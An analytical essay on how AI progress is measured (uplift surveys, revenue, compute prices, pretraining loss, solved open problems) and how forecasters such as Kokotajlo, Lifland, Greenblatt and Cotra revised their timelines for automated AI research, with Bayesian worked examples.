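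They argue that staff exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time unless it has grown. That is true if people always double the gain, reporting 20% when it is 10% and 200% when it is 100%, but not if they overstate their total speed by a constant factor. Dividing both survey answers by 1.2 gives 1.04 and 3.3, and (uplift − 1) then grows 56-fold in seven months instead of twelvefold. Dividing by 1.4, the error in METR's first trial, makes the earlier answer a slowdown, so there is no doubling time to calculate. The earlier uplift was so close to 1 that a modest error in it can produce almost any growth rate.

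Kwa's code figures allow a check that doesn't use surveys. Kwa's simplest model takes the square root of these figures, which gives an uplift of 1.6 in late 2025, 2.4 in early 2026 and 2.8 in the spring. Over those two quarters, (uplift − 1) doubled about every 3.6 months. But most of the rise came in the quarter when staff got Mythos Preview, and growth in the next quarter slowed to about eight months per doubling. This could be a jump followed by ordinary growth, and Anthropic's benchmark scores have the same ambiguity.

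### Revenue and the price of compute

Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Customers pay only for work that is useful to them, so revenue is evidence that gains carry over from tests to real jobs. Revenue lags behind ability because companies take time to adopt new tools. A model released in spring may still be gaining customers a year later.

Total revenue can also accelerate even if no single company's growth does, as Todd's breakdown by company showed. Suppose one company earns $10 billion a year and grows 3.5-fold annually, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd expected a shortage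 of compute to end that pace, and a burst of sales limited by the supply of chips is a poor measure of what the models can do.

The rental price of chips responds to demand within days. Todd argues that if AI could do a white-collar worker's job, companies would bid up the price until an hour of computing cost about as much as the work it replaced. Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year as chips improved, but in the four months before Todd's spring 2026 essay they rose by 30%, which put them about 46% above the old trend.

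Todd gives a price of about $2 an hour for an H100, a widely used AI chip, and $50 an hour for typical American white-collar work. Reaching $50 would take about twelve more rises of 30%, so the increase is a very early sign at most. It might also have had little to do with better AI, since prices rise when chip deliveries are late or more people use existing models. Todd wondered whether coding tools had caused a temporary surge in demand. Expensive compute also makes experiments more expensive, which weakens the case for lasting progress.

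Lifland and colleagues use revenue as a third way to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, alongside time horizons and uplift. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because each method only estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, the same model then calculates the date, and the same three people chose the inputs. Time horizons, Anthropic's revenue and effective compute also all grow roughly tenfold a year.

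### What pretraining loss adds

A company can measure a model's loss during training, long before customers see the model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The models were tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of their training. Pachocki also proposed that companies use loss to agree on limits to the pace of development.

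The unit is log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 options.

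Cotra and Denain got their sevenfold speed-up by fitting two straight lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

The ratio is sevenfold partly because the earlier years were so slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses though they came out almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have helped, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, when it solved the problem, applied two years of research to its models at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms, and the line bends at almost exactly that date. A stall followed by a catch-up makes the old slope too shallow and the new one too steep.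 From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, log-perplexity fell by 0.23 in about four years, and the 2026 pace is only about three times that average.

The measurement also has problems. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI began splitting text into longer pieces, each of which is harder to predict. Mowshowitz notes that the record may not correct for this. If it doesn't, newer models look worse than they should compared with GPT-4, which flattens the early part of the curve and exaggerates the later speed-up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's whole shape might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

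A change in training data could also lower the loss more than it raises general ability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public datasets and methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models by benchmark scores because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different data. OpenAI's record compares such models, so if the recent models learned from more code, they would predict OpenAI's code better without improving as much at everything else.

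Even a perfect record of loss would not show when particular abilities will arrive. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the 2026 pace and almost three years at the earlier pace. But nobody knows in advance what a model at 0.70 will be able to do, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which further weakens the link between loss and ability.

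### Problems that nobody had solved

In gw's judgment, GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Such a result avoids several faults of benchmarks. The answer can't have leaked into the training data, because nobody had it, and decades of failed attempts by mathematicians are better evidence of difficulty than an examiner's guess. It shows that AI can outperform top experts on at least some of their hardest work.

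The speed of AI progress is much harder to measure with solved problems than with benchmarks. Solutions arrive irregularly and have no common scale, and companies announce successes more often than failures. The count also depends on the number of attempts. If agents try 1,000 open problems with a 1% chance on each, they solve about ten. If a company can afford 5,000 attempts the next year, the same agents solve about 50, and a chart of solved problems would show fivefold growth with no improvement in the models.

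METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared public discoveries in several fields up to August 2026. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but optimisations showed no dramatic change. Optimisation is the closest of these fields to AI research, much of which consists of making training cheaper. The lack of dramatic change there is therefore evidence against the idea that mathematical ability carries over to AI research. It is weak evidence, because METR could see only public discoveries and AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret.

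Public contests in AI research provide another source of evidence. In one, people and agents compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. METR (2026) warns that agents may have read the winning ideas in published papers, that failed ideas are not recorded, and that tricks for a model with 124 million parameters may not work on one a thousand times larger. Mathematical proofs avoid the problem of scale, since a proof is valid whatever the size of the model that found it. However, a computer can check their answers, and companies train models for exactly this kind of work. Solved problems therefore confirm that the benchmark gains in mathematics are real, but do not show that AI has learned to choose a research direction.

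### Which measures can be wrong together

Several measures that point the same way are convincing only if one mistake couldn't account for all of them. Many of those in use could share a mistake:

| Possible shared error | Measures it would affect |
|---|---|
| People misjudge their own speed | Staff surveys, and forecasts based on uplift |
| Progress is limited to checkable work | Time horizons, mathematical proofs, software vulnerabilities |
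| One company is catching up | Anthropic's index, surveys, code output and revenue |
| More computing, not better AI | Revenue, agent use, experiments run, problems solved |

Anthropic's benchmark scores, its staff's answers and its code output all rose sharply around the arrival of Mythos Preview. A single unusually good model would have raised all three, so they are not three independent confirmations of an acceleration. OpenAI's loss record is more independent, because it comes from another company and involves neither tasks nor opinions. But OpenAI may also have been catching up, in its case with its own earlier plans.

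Measures with unrelated weaknesses would provide better support. METR could repeat its fixed-task trial with each new generation of models, using several research tasks and staff from more than one company, and have outsiders judge the results. Companies could publish each model's loss on a fixed text, along with the compute used. Anthropic became the second company to begin doing this when Kaplan published its loss curve in December 2026. Researchers' overconfidence can't lower a model's loss, and a change in training data can improve the trial results only if it helps people work faster. If uplift in the trials and loss at both companies kept improving faster than before for a year, without a matching surge in compute, that would be strong evidence that the change of pace is real and affects research.

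Revenue would strengthen the case if its growth also sped up at companies that weren't gaining market share. None of this evidence would settle how far AI still has to go. The required uplift of 20 is less sensitive to error than a time-horizon threshold, but it is still the forecasters' judgement.

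## How far a forecast should move, and how far forecasters have moved

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a suspected change of pace depends mainly on how long scores have been rising faster and how large the measurement error is.

### Three months of scores, and twelve

Suppose the frontier time horizon has been doubling every 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023. A forecaster sees a 20% chance that the doubling time has just halved to 65.5 days and an 80% chance that it hasn't changed. Over three months, the old pace would add 0.7 doublings and the new pace 1.4.

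METR's measurements are barely precise enough to tell those gains apart. Its 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, or 2.7 doublings. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.7 doublings, which is as large as the difference between the two predictions.

Now suppose the measured gain is exactly the 1.4 doublings that the faster pace predicts. The likelihood ratio is then:

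likelihood ratio = exp(d² / 2s²)

Here d is the difference between the two predicted gains and s is the standard deviation of the error. After three months both are about 0.7, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. The forecaster's odds go from 1 to 4 up to 1.6 to 4, so a 20% belief becomes 29%. Because d grows with time and the formula squares it, the evidence builds slowly at first and then very quickly:

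| Time at exactly the faster pace | Difference between predictions | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.7 doublings | 1.6 | 29% |
| 6 months | 1.4 doublings | 7 | 64% |
| 9 months | 2.1 doublings | 87 | 96% |
| 12 months | 2.8 doublings | 2,800 | 99.9% |

The calculation treats the starting horizon as known exactly. If that horizon has an independent error of the same size, the three-month ratio drops to 1.3 and the twelve-month ratio to about 50, so the 20% belief rises to 24% after three months or 93% after twelve. The calculation also ignores the scatter of real models around their trend, and the habit of looking for a change of pace only after an impressive release. But it uses only one measurement at the end of each period, and a real year would bring several models and other benchmarks.

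The largest simplification is the assumption that only two paces are possible. Three months of data hardly distinguish a doubled pace from one 1.5 times the old pace, because the likelihood ratio between them is only 1.1.

Going from 20% to 29% also moves the expected date only about five weeks earlier. Growing from a 27-hour horizon to a working year takes 6.2 doublings, or about 27 months at the old pace and 13 at the new one. Weighted by the forecaster's probabilities, the average is 24.0 months before the evidence and 22.8 after it.

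### Progress that a forecast already includes

Suppose two forecasters both expect AI's time horizon to double every 131 days, but one thinks AI needs a 100-hour horizon to automate research and the other thinks it needs 10,000 hours. Three months later, the horizon has grown by 0.7 doublings, as both predicted. The likelihood ratio between their views is therefore 1, and neither should change the date they forecast for automated research.

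Even when benchmark scores rise only at the expected rate, new models set a record every few months. Someone who moves their forecast earlier at each record counts the same trend repeatedly, which is an easy mistake to make when the new model is impressive.

How far a gain should move a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo thought progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. On that view, even a trend that merely continues is evidence for an earlier date, as Kokotajlo said in advance. By April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated the doubling time at four months. METR's figure of 3.6 months in November was close to that estimate, so it should have moved the forecast only slightly.

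### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts and the reasons for changing them, which makes it possible to see how much of each revision came from benchmark scores. These are the medians for an Automated Coder:

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

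The December update moved the dates later, mostly because the project had corrected its model. With Lifland's median settings, the model behind *AI 2027* had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, in January 2027. The new model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project said about two of those five years came from giving AI less credit for speeding up research before the milestone, partly because the old model had a bug and neglected diminishing returns. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did including compute for experiments. Changes to other settings added the last year. Of that, 0.6 years, or about an eighth of the whole change, came from new benchmark data showing that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

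Lifland's own median forecast moved from 2030 to mid-2032, half as far as the model's. Lifland had set the 2030 median later than the model's output because the model might contain unknown mistakes, and it did contain some.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers made the change look even larger by comparing the old forecast's most likely year with the new forecast's median. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year, so this comparison shows a delay even if the forecast has not changed.

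In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median forecast about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed this to faster-than-expected progress in agentic coding "over the last 3-5 months". Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. They cited the faster trend on METR's revised tasks, newly tested models that had stayed on the fast trend, and their further analysis of the older data.

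Only the second reason was about new progress. METR's revision of its tasks had already shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, mainly by remeasuring existing models. That reduction equals most of Kokotajlo's change and all of Lifland's. The two forecasters may have used a different trend, so the match could be partly a coincidence. But an update that sounds like a reaction to a few months of progress may result as much from better measurement of the previous three years.

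Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. We can estimate the effect of each change by assuming every doubling takes equally long. By Todd's figure, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, which is 12.6 doublings short of three working years. Those doublings would take 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year would cut the time to 44 months. The faster pace accounts for about three-quarters of this 25-month reduction, and the rest comes from a judgement about what the job requires. Kokotajlo's actual revision was smaller, probably because later doublings are shorter in the project's model.

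Other evidence pointed the same way in April. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also still predicted automated research sooner than the project did, though the project gave their predictions only a little weight.

Lifland and colleagues described their August forecasts as little changed, though the medians moved another five to seven months earlier. They were somewhat more confident because of their new uplift and revenue methods. They also decided to assume in all their forecasts that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, which some of them had not assumed before. Part of any difference between April and August may therefore come from a change in what they were forecasting.

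The August medians also don't show how much the forecasters differed in their uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but Halstead thought it was too confident and lowered the figure to 60%.

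### The November revision

Less than three months later, in the November update, all the forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given that milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at almost all intellectual tasks would arrive before 2028. It named METR's assessment of Anthropic as its most important source.

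Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment to calculate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This matches the ratio of METR's figures for progress, which are twice the old pace with AI and about 1.2 times the old pace without it. In Kokotajlo's August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

Such a surprise should also make a forecaster doubt the model. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model and thought a speed-up this large had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. The model gave it a 4% chance, so observing it multiplies the odds that the model is right by 0.04/0.30, which cuts confidence in the model to 35%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. Their median of February 2027 still came from the few simulations in the existing model that matched METR's estimate. If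 the model is wrong in some deeper way, those simulations are a poor guide to what happens next.

Their simpler methods gave later dates. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating researchers' own estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. The model's predictions also moved later when they added a requirement that the simulations match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because that figure implied slower growth than most of the selected simulations had.

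Lifland's August forecast gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which implies roughly a 20% chance before 2028. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build, so its chance must have been no higher. To justify Lifland's revision from at most about 20% to more than 50%, the new evidence would need a likelihood ratio of roughly 4 or more.

Three months of benchmark scores could not justify that, but METR's assessment covered a year and drew on internal records as well as scores. A ratio of 4 is reasonable if METR was right about both the pace and its cause. If it was right only about the pace, the faster trend still supports an earlier date, but there is much less reason to expect further acceleration.

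### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasters can also test a scenario by checking its early predictions against what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025. In that scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

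The 65% is an average of very different results:

- The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors had published, which contained an error.

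Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the overall figure from 65% to 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction, while uplift was only 17% of the predicted amount. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute most of that shortfall to having overestimated uplift at the start.

By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. In November they judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario, although it had been the weakest result in February. Part of this turnaround must reflect real change, but they had also switched from their own estimates of the speed-up to METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up one company.

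The *AI 2027* scenario was extremely fast, so being behind it doesn't mean that progress was slow. Grading the scenario is useful mainly because its authors wrote their predictions down beforehand. Forecasters in a survey about 2025 made a similar mixture of errors, overestimating the year's final SWE-bench score (88% predicted, 81% achieved) and underestimating AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

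### Greenblatt and Cotra

Greenblatt's revisions are easier to evaluate because they give probabilities for fixed dates. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In August, after GPT-5's release, Greenblatt lowered this to about 15%. The chance by the start of 2033 fell less, from 50% to 45%. The 2029 revision amounts to treating the year's evidence as about half as likely if automation came by then as if it didn't.

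Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days. Reaching one-month tasks at 80% success by the start of 2028 would take a doubling every 96 days, which he considered about 25% likely. He thought automating research engineering would then probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of research perhaps three to 18 months after that.

A reader objected that this was too much to conclude from one model, and that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research (2025) blog that most of the update came from the whole year's progress, and that the release was just an occasion to write it up. That is a fair answer, but progress was still faster than Greenblatt expected. In November 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of about 110 days, closer to the 96 days Greenblatt had thought unlikely than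 to the expected 170.

In April 2026, Greenblatt raised the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Greenblatt had been surprised by how well AI handled very large software tasks whose results are easy to check, and described the new probabilities as unstable. The two revisions nearly cancelled out, leaving the estimate only a little above the 25% of early 2025.

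In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The forecast needed revising within weeks. Starting from METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6, doubling every 131 days would bring the horizon to about 60 hours by December. The January forecast gave too little probability to such a result, given how uncertain the recent pace already was.

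Cotra raised the horizon forecast more than fourfold but kept the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters had nearly persuaded Cotra that 10% was too high, and the new measurement made it seem about right again. Cotra didn't raise it because automating research also takes judgement and creativity, in which AI still seemed weaker than people. A forecaster can therefore change a benchmark prediction a lot without changing a timeline, if the ability the benchmark measures was not the main obstacle.

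### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's longer view

In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that it was hard to get ordinary, humanlike work out of language models, and named their lack of continual learning as an obstacle (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Earlier in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but by November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

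Patel dates the change to the preceding three months, but much of the evidence covers a longer period. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics, from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel also cites METR's assessment and Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

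The argument depends on AI research being like the parts of mathematics that AI does well. Toby Ord pointed out that AI showed little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because companies want methods that work and care little for theory. If so, persistence and combining known ideas might be enough. That is plausible for making training cheaper, although public optimisation results have not accelerated dramatically, which is slight evidence against it.

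Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had seen much of the same evidence and kept a longer timeline. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

Moving a forecast from 20% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. In the worked example, six months at the faster pace provides more than that. More scores at the same pace might still not persuade Erdil, because both sides already expect fast progress in the near term. They disagree about whether AI systems could keep improving themselves for long with a fixed supply of compute, which Erdil doubts. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold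 laundry at roughly human speed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should have moved earlier that month but thought that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. AI companies had been describing their acceleration for months. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Both criticisms can be right, since someone who ignores evidence for months can react too strongly to the report that finally persuades them.

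### Why revisions should not be predictable

Before the three months in the worked example begin, the forecaster can calculate how the results might change a 20% belief that the pace has doubled. The measured gain has a 69% chance of landing closer to the new pace's prediction than to the old one's if the pace has doubled, and a 31% chance if it hasn't. The forecaster should therefore expect such a result 39% of the time, and it would raise the belief to 36% on average. The other 61% of the time, the belief would fall to 10% on average. The weighted average of 36% and 10% is 20%, which is the belief the forecaster started with.

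A forecaster who expects new evidence of any kind to raise a probability on average should raise it now. A move in one direction can still be more likely than a move in the other, as long as the less likely move would be proportionally larger.

Kokotajlo came close to breaking this rule in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, mentioning private information that pointed to shorter timelines and expecting the next revision to move in that direction, which the April revision did. Kokotajlo had also leaned towards later dates out of caution. That may be sensible for someone whose forecasts attract public attention, but it makes future revisions more likely to shift to earlier dates.

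A median date can drift predictably even when the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year, however many years have already passed. Their median is always about six and a half years away, so the median date moves a year later for every year without AGI. The chance that AGI arrives during the year offsets this predictable delay. Tracking the probability of AGI by a fixed date is therefore a better way to look for bias than tracking a median.

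The longest public records are only of medians. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. It then moved later twice, reaching 2035 by November. Kokotajlo's fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then rose in steps to December 2030. Both medians moved earlier again in 2026.

If each revision were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would go the same way about one time in 16. Lifland's early run of revisions in the same direction suggests a slow reaction to new evidence, which fits Lifland's own account. In 2021 Lifland leaned towards later dates, believing that people who work on AI tend to expect it too soon, and a year later admitted to having badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. But one run by one person is weak evidence, and the two forecasters work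 together, so their records are not independent.

### Overreaction and underreaction

To measure whether a forecaster's probability for a fixed event moves too much, you can square each change and add up the squares until the question is settled. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the total should average p × (1 − p), where p is the starting probability. Someone who starts at 20% should expect a total of 0.16. A single move from 20% to 60% reaches that total, and moving back to 20% doubles it. A calibrated forecaster may do this occasionally, but one who does it regularly is overreacting.

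Greenblatt started at 25%, and the squared changes in a forecast that starts there should add up to about 0.19 on average by the time the question resolves. The moves to 15% and then to just under 30% add up to about 0.03. This gives no sign of overreaction, but the question has about two years left, and one forecaster's path wouldn't be enough evidence anyway. Testing for overreaction would take many forecasters, or many questions, with probabilities recorded throughout.

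Opinion among people who follow AI has swung more widely. According to Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, short timelines spread in early 2025 after the first reasoning models, but in the second half of the year forecasts became longer than they had been before those models. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls explaining the shift to longer forecasts in a video just as opinion reversed again. GPT-5 had disappointed the public although it was on trend, and Epoch's index had kept rising at its faster pace throughout.

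That pattern looks like overreaction, because opinion changed direction twice while the main measure of progress didn't. But few people recorded probabilities at each stage, and they may also have been reacting to other evidence, such as how useful coding agents had become. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" in October 2025 and praised them two months later, after trying new ones.

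The 2026 revisions look more like underreaction. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt, Cotra and Patel all moved at least one forecast earlier, and several did so more than once. But they read the same reports and talk to one another. In August 2025, for example, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. Their surprises may therefore reflect just one or two independent errors. People who change their minds also attract more attention.

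No milestone date in this record has been settled yet. If nobody has built a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, that alone won't show that the November revision was too large, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time. More evidence also may not reduce the forecasters' uncertainty. One forecaster wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that a year of data should reduce it on average, but that the possible dates might spread over more years if timelines came to look longer.

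The best way to judge a forecaster's revision is to compare it with the one they said beforehand they would make. In METR's pilot survey, eight experts and ten superforecasters said how likely they would consider rapid acceleration if AI achieved certain hypothetical test results. Kokotajlo did part of this in December 2025, writing that a fourfold or greater rise in AI revenue during 2026, or a benchmark trend that kept its pace, would be evidence for shorter timelines. The April revision shortened the timeline by a year and a half, but Kokotajlo had not said how far each result should move the date, so there is no earlier figure to compare the revision with.
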